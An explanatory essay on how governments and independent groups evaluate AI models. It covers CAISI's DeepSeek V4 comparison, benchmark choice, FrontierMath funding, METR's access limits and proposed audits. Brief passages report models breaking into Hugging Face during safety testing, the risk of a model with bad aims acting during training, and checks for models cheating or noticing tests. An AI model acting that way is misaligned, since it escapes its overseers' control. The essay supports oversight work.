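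Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In passages that MeriTalk quotes, CAISI had been more careful, saying that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and warning that the measurements had known limitations.

Members of Congress also used the report. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood hopes the report will win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The security results are relevant to such a ban, but the capability results are not, because officials don't need a law to keep them from using a weaker model.

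### From right and wrong answers to "8 months"

In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but put it about 8 months behind the best American models.

The calculation uses item response theory, with AI models in place of students and benchmark tasks in place of exam questions. CAISI chose the simplest version, which gives each task a single parameter, its difficulty δ. The chance p that a model with ability θ solves the task is:

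p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of successes and failures. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took somewhat different tests.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

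p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out. The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time (12.5/13.5).

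| DeepSeek V4's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The gap on a whole benchmark is usually smaller than the gap in the middle row, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks were like those in the first row and half like those in the last, DeepSeek V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%.

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date to express the capability gap in months. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly 8 months earlier. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's best models and found that the American line was about 8 months ahead. GPT-5.5 plays no part in the match between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5. The 8-month figure depends on when American models reached DeepSeek V4's level, while the factor of 12.5 depends on how far they have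 advanced since.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek V4's score of 800. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by some 460 points in 8 months, or 57 a month, so 28 points equals only about two weeks of progress. But that margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, which can make a much larger difference. The score also rests on the assumption that a single ability explains success at everything. DeepSeek V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind at hacking, so its score, like *g*, summarises an uneven set of results.

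### GPQA-Diamond and PortBench

CAISI's results differed greatly between benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is a selection from the public GPQA science questions. In PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, the model rewrites working command-line programs in another programming language, and CAISI measures the percentage of hidden checks each new version passes.

| Benchmark | Availability | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
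|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 32% | 32%, partly estimated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Limited access | 79% | no result | 46% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 78% | 41% | 44% |

DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on public tests, which could explain why it did worse on private ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI repeated the GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result, so DeepSeek had not invented that score, but it might still have trained on similar questions.

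A more suspicious explanation is that a government with a stake in the outcome reported a result that only it can reproduce. In May CAISI promised to describe PortBench in depth, but its July report on another Chinese model described the test in two sentences. If some of the tasks are unfair, nobody outside the government can find them the way Daniel Lowen found the mistake in the pyramid question.

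The contrast is smaller than both explanations assume. GPQA-Diamond can't show a large gap in percentage points because both models score close to 100%. GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly are 24 to 1 and DeepSeek V4's are 9 to 1, a factor of 2.7. On PortBench the factor is 4.5, so the gap is still larger there, but by much less than the difference between 34 percentage points on PortBench and 6 on GPQA-Diamond suggests. The tests also measure different skills, and DeepSeek V4 did just as badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public.

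GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is a useful comparison because its overall score of 749 is close to DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek had trained unusually hard for public tests, V4 should have beaten GPT-5.4 mini by more on those tests than on PortBench. V4 led by 3 points on PortBench, 3 on GPQA-Diamond and 1 on SWE-bench Verified. Its lead was slightly larger only in mathematics, at 3 to 7 points. So the results give little reason to think that DeepSeek overfitted more than OpenAI did, though both may have overfitted.

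The suspicious explanation has more support, even if CAISI acted in good faith. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes the large gap to three benchmarks. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on DeepSeek V4 and used item response theory to estimate the rest. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and PortBench is private. These three benchmarks made up half the total weight of the nine tests that DeepSeek V4 took. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, and the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test DeepSeek V4 took in their subject (20% each), while PortBench was one of two in software engineering (10%).

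Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple set-up for programming tasks, instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use. This probably understates what all the models can do, but nobody has shown that it hurts DeepSeek V4 more than GPT-5.5. Brand and Lambert disagree about how far ahead closed models are, and Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

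### Whether CAISI chose its tests in advance

CAISI wrote that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not choose benchmarks based on results. This would rule out the worst suspicion, that it looked for tests that DeepSeek V4 would fail. But CAISI did not link to a dated plan, and its earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't serve as one. CAISI used four of that evaluation's eight benchmarks again for DeepSeek V4, but the three that Brand and Lambert single out were not among the eight.

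CAISI had good reason to add harder tests, because the best models already scored around 90% on several of the old ones. Without a dated list, though, readers can't tell whether it added them before or after it saw DeepSeek V4's results. In one graph, CAISI also selected benchmarks in a way the commitment was supposed to prevent. Beside the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, it showed those from its own suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The overall score included all nine tests, but readers who saw only the graph would get a more lopsided impression.

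CAISI is probably telling the truth about its suite, since it has also published findings that don't suit an administration eager to show American dominance. In May it reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its cost finding in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against that model, which comes from another Chinese company. CAISI also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, because the model scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

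Still, readers have to take CAISI's word for the commitment. CAISI could remove that doubt by preregistering its next test suite, with a cryptographic fingerprint of any private test, before the next Chinese model comes out.

### Other estimates of the gap

DeepSeek concedes in its technical paper that DeepSeek V4 is "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. Chris McGuire quotes this figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) and calls it broadly consistent with estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead. Epoch AI also uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into an index. According to Brand and Lambert, that index has shown a gap of 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

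CAISI's July report implies a shorter lag than its May report. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| Estimates cited by McGuire, April 2026 | Chinese models in general | About 7 months |
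| Epoch AI's index, to May 2026 | Best available at each date | 3 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

CAISI changed its tests between May and July, so its two overall figures don't show that the gap shrank from eight months to six. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a new hacking test.

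The estimates agree that Chinese models were behind. DeepSeek had good reason to dispute that and did not, which makes the finding more credible than any endorsement from Lutnick could. The remaining dispute is over a difference of a few months.

The lag of a few months has supported several political arguments. McGuire argues that it shows American restrictions on chip exports are working, and that closing the loopholes could extend the lead to years. The lag alone can't show that the restrictions are working, because nobody has measured what it would be without them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that gave "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies were adopting Chinese models, and called for an American alternative. Lutnick had described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". Both descriptions fit a model 8 months behind,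 and both supported arguments against relying on Chinese AI.

### How mandates change

The Biden administration created CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Lutnick complained that regulation had limited innovators and said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST's March 2026 list of priorities for CAISI includes tracking competition with China and shaping international conditions to support the adoption of American AI. An office whose job includes promoting American AI has a conflict of interest when it compares American and Chinese models, even if its staff are honest.

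Other governments have changed their language too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Nine countries and the European Union had set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

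The term "measurement" may help credibility, because people who disagree about the dangers of AI can all want accurate tests. But someone still has to decide which abilities to measure. The network's members have not agreed on whether evaluators should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm.

Governments also control what their evaluators publish. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order called for a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, with the National Security Agency deciding when to share results with developers and researchers. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing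 where possible, and praised the unit's public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

CAISI published two more assessments that July, both of Chinese models. It tests American models under voluntary agreements, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May. NIST says such agreements include sharing results confidentially. American models appear in CAISI's public comparisons, but readers learn far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models' safeguards. The overall picture would be skewed even if every published figure were accurate, as it is when journals print only positive findings.

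CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has become less secure since then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings, while others think a closer connection could bring the center more influence and money. Its annual allocation of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

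No law sets out what CAISI has to do or obliges anyone to listen to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested one of them a few days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. The White House had also removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. A bill in Congress would write the center's duties into law. To protect the center's credibility, the law would also need to require it to publish every completed evaluation by a fixed deadline, whichever country's model did badly, except for details that would help an attacker.

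### What common standards ask for

CAISI has drafted voluntary guidance for evaluators, including itself. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

The international network's 2026 guide, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on that draft and describes preregistration as best practice. It asks evaluators to:

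- define what they are measuring, and why, before they run the test;
- adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions, then report results only from a separate set;
- keep complete logs, including the exact version of the model and every setting;
- report the uncertainty in the results;
- read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or noticed that it was being tested.

The rule about separate questions addresses the same problem that Meta's 27 private models raised, except that here the evaluator is choosing among prompts instead of models. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final result.

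CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 follows much of this advice. It gives the settings, the budgets and a margin of error for each overall score. But the guide doesn't cover the most disputed parts of CAISI's work: tests of how models tend to behave, such as the count of party narratives, and the interpretation of results, such as Lutnick's claim of dominance. It also leaves to other documents most of the detail on AI agents, which PortBench and the hacking test involve.

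The guide's advice on fairness is also hard to apply. Giving every model the same prompt and tools makes scores comparable, but scores from a prompt that doesn't suit a model are poor evidence of what that model can do. Under the guide, the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. CAISI's simple set-up is defensible if the aim is to learn which model is better under identical conditions, but Brand and Lambert have the better argument if the aim is to learn how far behind China is, because Chinese users will choose whatever tools work best.

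The network has not resolved the conflict over secrecy either. Its members agree that others should be able to replicate published results, but the guide recommends private questions to protect against contamination. Nobody outside CAISI can replicate a PortBench score. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AITE programme grades models on exclusive data. That programme therefore has the same difficulty. The network still lists what evaluators should share as an open question.

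### Testing by several states

A second government could check a private test without making it public. In July 2026 Britain and the United States jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. They also used a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

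Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also said their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

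Joint testing makes it harder for one government to suppress or exaggerate a result, because officials in the other would know. A public benchmark also lets outsiders check part of the work. Repeating a test can show how much its details affect the score. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI's report earlier that month gave 21.4%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The ranking is the same, but the difference is more than twice that margin, so something CAISI's margin didn't account for must have affected the score.

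Britain and the United States are close allies, however, and China isn't a member of the network. Agreement between Britain and the United States protects a result better from American domestic politics than from an interest they share. Singapore, which belongs to the network and has close ties with both Washington and Beijing, would be a more convincing choice to rerun PortBench on DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5. CAISI could share the tasks in confidence and agree beforehand that Singapore would publish whatever it found.

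A Chinese institute could already run ExploitBench on Chinese models, but it couldn't fully repeat the comparison with American models. CAISI and its British counterpart tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public can only use versions with the safeguards on. If those versions refused to attempt an exploit, a Chinese evaluator would record a lower score for the American models and could report a smaller gap.

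## Independent evaluators, their access and their funding

Private organisations also test AI models, and they don't answer to a minister or a president. But they usually need a company's permission to examine a model before its release, and some take the company's money. In the 1970s the publishers of the SAT college entrance exam had similar control over the evidence about their test until a government agency demanded the data.

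### Coaching for the SAT

The College Board sponsors the SAT, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) develops and runs it. McKibben (1978) reported in *Release of Report on Testing Would Contradict ETS Claims* that ETS had told students for years that cramming was a waste of time because the exam measured aptitude, not achievement. If a few weeks of paid lessons could raise a score, the SAT would partly measure whether a family could afford them, and students who had followed ETS's advice not to cram would have been at a disadvantage.

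Much of the publishers' evidence came from their own studies. Briggs (2002), in *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*, describes three studies from the 1950s that the College Board sponsored and ETS researchers carried out. The largest coaching effect they found was about 20 points on a section scored from 200 to 800. In one of the studies, the result depended on the comparison group, as coached students gained 18 points more in mathematics than uncoached students at one school but only 6 points more than those at another.

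In 1976 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, began investigating the coaching schools. It subpoenaed enrolment records for 1975 to 1977 from three New York companies and the students' scores from the College Board. For comparison, it randomly selected test-takers from high schools in the same areas. Data on family background and school record came from a questionnaire that students fill in when they take the SAT.

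The FTC's Boston office studied three coaching companies, one of which had too few students to analyse. Kaplan, the best known, taught four hours a week for ten weeks, and the third company taught 24 hours in total. The office concluded that Kaplan raised verbal scores by as much as 55 points. Testing experts told McKibben that ETS might press the FTC to bury the report, though ETS denied pressing the agency. An FTC spokesman said, "We can publish it fully or not at all, and everything in between."

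The FTC released the report in 1979, but its staff warned of "several major flaws in the data analysis", according to The Michigan Daily's *Private coaching schools could boost test scores* (1979). The FTC's Boston office had not accounted for differences in family background and school record between students who paid for coaching and those who didn't. Another FTC office redid the analysis to account for them, and then two ETS researchers analysed the same data.

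| Analysis of Kaplan's students | Verbal gain from coaching | Mathematics gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's Boston office, 1978 | Up to 55 points | Up to 40 |
| FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, 1979 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |
| Stroud, at ETS, 1980 | About 30 | About 30 |
| Rock, at ETS, 1980 | 11 or 17 | About 30 |

At the other company, both the FTC's second analysis and Stroud's found effects too small to distinguish from zero.

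Stroud used the uncoached students to predict what each coached student would have scored without lessons, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Rock suspected that students who sign up for coaching are already improving faster than others. To check, he looked at students who took a preliminary test, then the SAT, then Kaplan's course and then the SAT again. Their verbal scores had risen unusually fast before the course began, so he subtracted that head start:

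coaching effect = extra gain with coaching − extra gain the same students would have made anyway

Briggs puts Rock's verbal estimate at 17 points, while an ETS report, *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* (Messick, 1980), puts it at 11. Messick also warned that even the 20 to 30 points from the FTC's analysis combined the effect of coaching with differences between students who chose it and those who didn't. Regression can't remove a difference that nobody measured, such as how badly a student wanted a better score. A randomised experiment could, but in one attempt in San Francisco only 35 of the 68 students stayed to the end.

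The test publishers partly changed their position on coaching. Slack and Porter (1980), in *The scholastic aptitude test*, argued that training could raise scores and that students had suffered by believing otherwise. By 1981 ETS accepted that long-term training could work but still called short-term coaching ineffective. In The Harvard Crimson's *Butting Heads With the Test Makers* (1981), a College Board official agreed that the Board's rhetoric had shifted but denied that it had deliberately misled anyone. Federal Trade Commission staff (1981) estimated that coaching at one school raised scores by about 25 points a section. They found that even the 1979–80 materials for students did not seem to reflect the fact that coaching could produce meaningful gains, and the College Board said it would revise them.

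The coaching companies had exaggerated too. Two decades later they were claiming that their courses raised scores by an average of 100 to 140 points over both sections. But students usually improve when they retake the test, even without coaching. Briggs compared coached and uncoached students in a national sample and estimated that commercial coaching added about 3 to 20 points in the verbal section and 10 to 28 in mathematics.

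The dispute narrowed because the FTC could compel both the coaching companies and the College Board to hand over data. It also helped that ETS, which had a strong interest in finding a small effect, analysed the same data and still found a gain of about 30 points in mathematics. The FTC was independent, but its first analysis was poor, and its leaders could have withheld the report.

### FrontierMath

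Unlike the FTC, Epoch AI has to negotiate for what it needs. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new mathematics problems, of which leading models solved less than 2%. It kept the problems unpublished to prevent contamination. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) describes the disclosures that followed.

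OpenAI had paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI said so publicly only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and it had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore test each new version of a model whenever it liked.

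Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work. After a contractor complained online, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI later acknowledged that, although it had needed permission to name OpenAI in public, nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

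| Stage | Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians write the problems | Contributors know who is paying and who will see their work | Epoch AI told some of them, but not systematically |
| Benchmark announced, November 2024 | The public knows who paid | Epoch AI had asked for OpenAI's permission but did not yet have it |
| o3 score announced, December 2024 | Readers know what the developer had seen | Epoch AI named OpenAI but did not explain its ownership or access |
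| OpenAI holds the solutions | An enforceable ban on training with them | The agreement was only verbal |
| Outsiders want to check the score | A held-out test | Epoch AI was still finishing it |

In his apology, Besiroglu said the held-out set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Epoch AI said in its clarification that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. It could have tested many versions and announced the best score, as companies could on Chatbot Arena, but this would have added little to the score. If o3 attempted all 300 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would be at most about 5 points too high. Choosing the best version therefore can't explain a rise from 2% to 25%, but training on the solutions could, which is why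 the verbal promise not to do so mattered so much.

The held-out set would have been a weak check even if Epoch AI had finished it in time. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems, its score on the 50 held-out problems would have to be about 13 points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap, so a model that could really solve only 15% of such problems could easily pass. OpenAI would also receive the text of the 50 problems, though not the solutions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

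Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. These promises deal with the first three failures in the table, but they don't prevent a company from owning the test the public uses to judge its models.

### What independence consists of

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. METR, for example, has stricter rules about money than Epoch AI, but it relies on AI companies for access.

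METR depends on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was previously open to them. In her fundraising post *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, the conditions were that the donors not be senior decision-makers and that their donations make up less than half of METR's funding. The companies still give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for both research and evaluations. If a company ended this after an unwelcome report, METR would have to pay for access or do without.

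Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among its paying clients, and its 2026 projects for OpenAI include an audit of the FrontierMath data. When choosing projects, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial control, and it tries to charge at least what consultants would so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. Its largest donor is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which has given about $48 million since 2022, around 96% of the total value of the listed donations whose size Epoch AI states.

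Donors can also have opinions about AI. METR's stated mission is to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. A sceptic can reasonably ask whether its donors would keep funding it if its results suggested there was little to fear. Refusing company money doesn't remove this concern, though sceptics can at least check the data METR publishes.

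Evaluators have more control over their tests of public models than over their tests of unreleased ones. METR chose the tasks for its time horizon measure, and Epoch AI can run whichever benchmarks it likes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to unreleased models through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can then strongly influence what an evaluator examines and when, and what it publishes.

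### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 several evaluators told Axios that companies were giving them much less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. METR's larger collection has 228 tasks, and METR has usually given each model about eight attempts per task. If an attempt takes an hour on average and the company allows ten at a time, all the attempts take nearly eight days. In three days, METR could make only about three attempts per task.

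Fewer attempts make it easier to miss a dangerous ability that works only occasionally. If a model can break into a particular system one time in ten, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is:

eight attempts: 1 − 0.9^8 = 57%

three attempts: 1 − 0.9^3 = 27%

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks these problems have a common cause. Companies give access voluntarily, he told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR acknowledges in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that whether it acts as an auditor would depend partly on whether companies are keen to work with it and provide the necessary access.

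Good tests also cost money. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to make a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of testing models.

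Even if evaluators get more time before release, their tests might come too late to prevent harm. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine it earlier. They would need much deeper access to do so. METR has obtained some of this access for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

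### Secrecy and former colleagues

Evaluators have to keep what companies show them confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A leak could harm the company and end METR's access, so these precautions are sensible. But they mean outsiders may never learn of an evaluation that a company cut short or kept private.

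A public register could reduce the problem of unpublished evaluations without revealing any secrets. The evaluator would record a coded entry when it began work, then have to disclose within a fixed period which company was involved and whether the results had been published. If not, it would also have to name who decided against publishing. Readers could then see how many evaluations had gone unpublished, much as they could see how many studies had if every experiment were a registered report.

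People also move between companies and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. An evaluator that hired nobody from industry would lose valuable expertise, because few people learn how the most advanced models work without spending time at a company that builds them. Employees who hope to join a company whose model they are testing are probably a greater risk than those who have left industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend that people wait before moving in either direction and that auditors disclose their financial relationships.

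### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to face something like a financial audit. Besides evaluating capabilities, auditors would examine security, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, and they would check each company's claims against evidence that the public can't see.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to conduct an audit at the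 third or fourth level.

Labelling the levels would help readers more than a general promise of "independent testing". Readers of a first-level report would know that the auditor had taken much of what the company said on trust. An audit would also lapse when its main assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. But the level recommended for most advanced AI matches what the best evaluators already do, so the proposal would improve on their work only where companies accepted the second level.

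Standard contracts might make auditors more independent. Without them, a company can approach several auditors and choose the most lenient. If each of three auditors had a 30% chance of approving weak safeguards, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would approve would be about 66%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent this. They also want auditors to define their own criteria instead of just confirming a company's chosen tests.

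Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could benefit from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. They have relevant experience, but also an interest in a larger market for audits. Like the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, they did not all have to endorse the whole text.

### Who should pay and who should qualify

A company that pays its auditor can punish it by withholding the fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. One possibility is a pooled fund to which every large developer contributes in proportion to its size. A board that the companies don't control would choose the evaluators and assign them to models. No company could then withhold an evaluator's fee, and the fund could own benchmarks such as FrontierMath on behalf of everyone. But companies would still control access to their models unless contributing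 also committed them to a minimum period of testing. They would also have a strong incentive to influence the choice of board members.

Licensing addresses a different problem, evaluators who are incompetent or too eager to please. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, under government-approved standards. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would not require a licence.

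A licensing body could also exclude critics, particularly if it faced political pressure like that on CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Legislators could limit this risk by requiring a licence only for official audits and letting anyone test public models and publish the results. Daniel Lowen had no qualifications when he found the mistake in the pyramid question, and neither he nor Slack and Porter needed ETS's approval to criticise its test.

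### Six companies and their auditors

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. In December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

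| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

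The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order of its other deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards are internal, so each company could choose both the rules and the auditor. A favorable report would then show that the company had followed its own rules, which may be useful to know but is little evidence of what its models can do.

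Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the September accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a firm helps design a company's safeguards, then assesses them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her objection is sound. The FrontierMath agreement also left out important terms, and the people who relied on the benchmark found out only after the score was public.

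The companies could fix much of this when they sign the contracts. They could publish the scope, the fee and any other business they have with the auditor, and give up the right to block unfavourable findings. They would still need to keep some details secret, such as working instructions for an attack.

### When nothing follows from a result

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that a test can protect the public only if someone has to act on a bad result, and that no rule requires anyone to. Meanwhile, a company can mention its outside testers whenever someone asks whether a model is safe. Evaluators list the companies as partners and avoid antagonising them for fear of losing access, so the public may take their silence as reassurance.

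The campaigners also object that evaluations leave the burden of proof with whoever thinks a model is dangerous. A company may release the model unless somebody proves the danger, but the campaigners think the company should have to show that the model is safe. In the court cases over IQ tests, the side with the burden of proof tended to lose because the evidence was poor. An evaluator with three days and limited access will probably struggle to prove danger for the same reason.

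A test that finds nothing can indeed provide very little reassurance. Suppose that, before a test, there is a 20% chance that a model has the occasional hacking ability described above. With three attempts, a test would miss it 73% of the time. If the model fails all three, the chance that it has the ability is still:

(0.20 × 0.73) / (0.20 × 0.73 + 0.80) = 15%

With eight attempts it would fall to about 10%. In both cases, a company could truthfully announce that "outside experts found no dangerous hacking ability", but the announcement would reassure most readers more than it should.

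Supporters of evaluations reply that legislators can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators develop the methods now, a future law can make them compulsory. Supporters can also point to cases, cited by Brundage and colleagues, in which tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

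METR developed an early version of a policy under which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models reach certain levels of ability. Many developers have since adopted similar policies. These policies tie evaluation results to safeguards, but the companies wrote them themselves and can change them.

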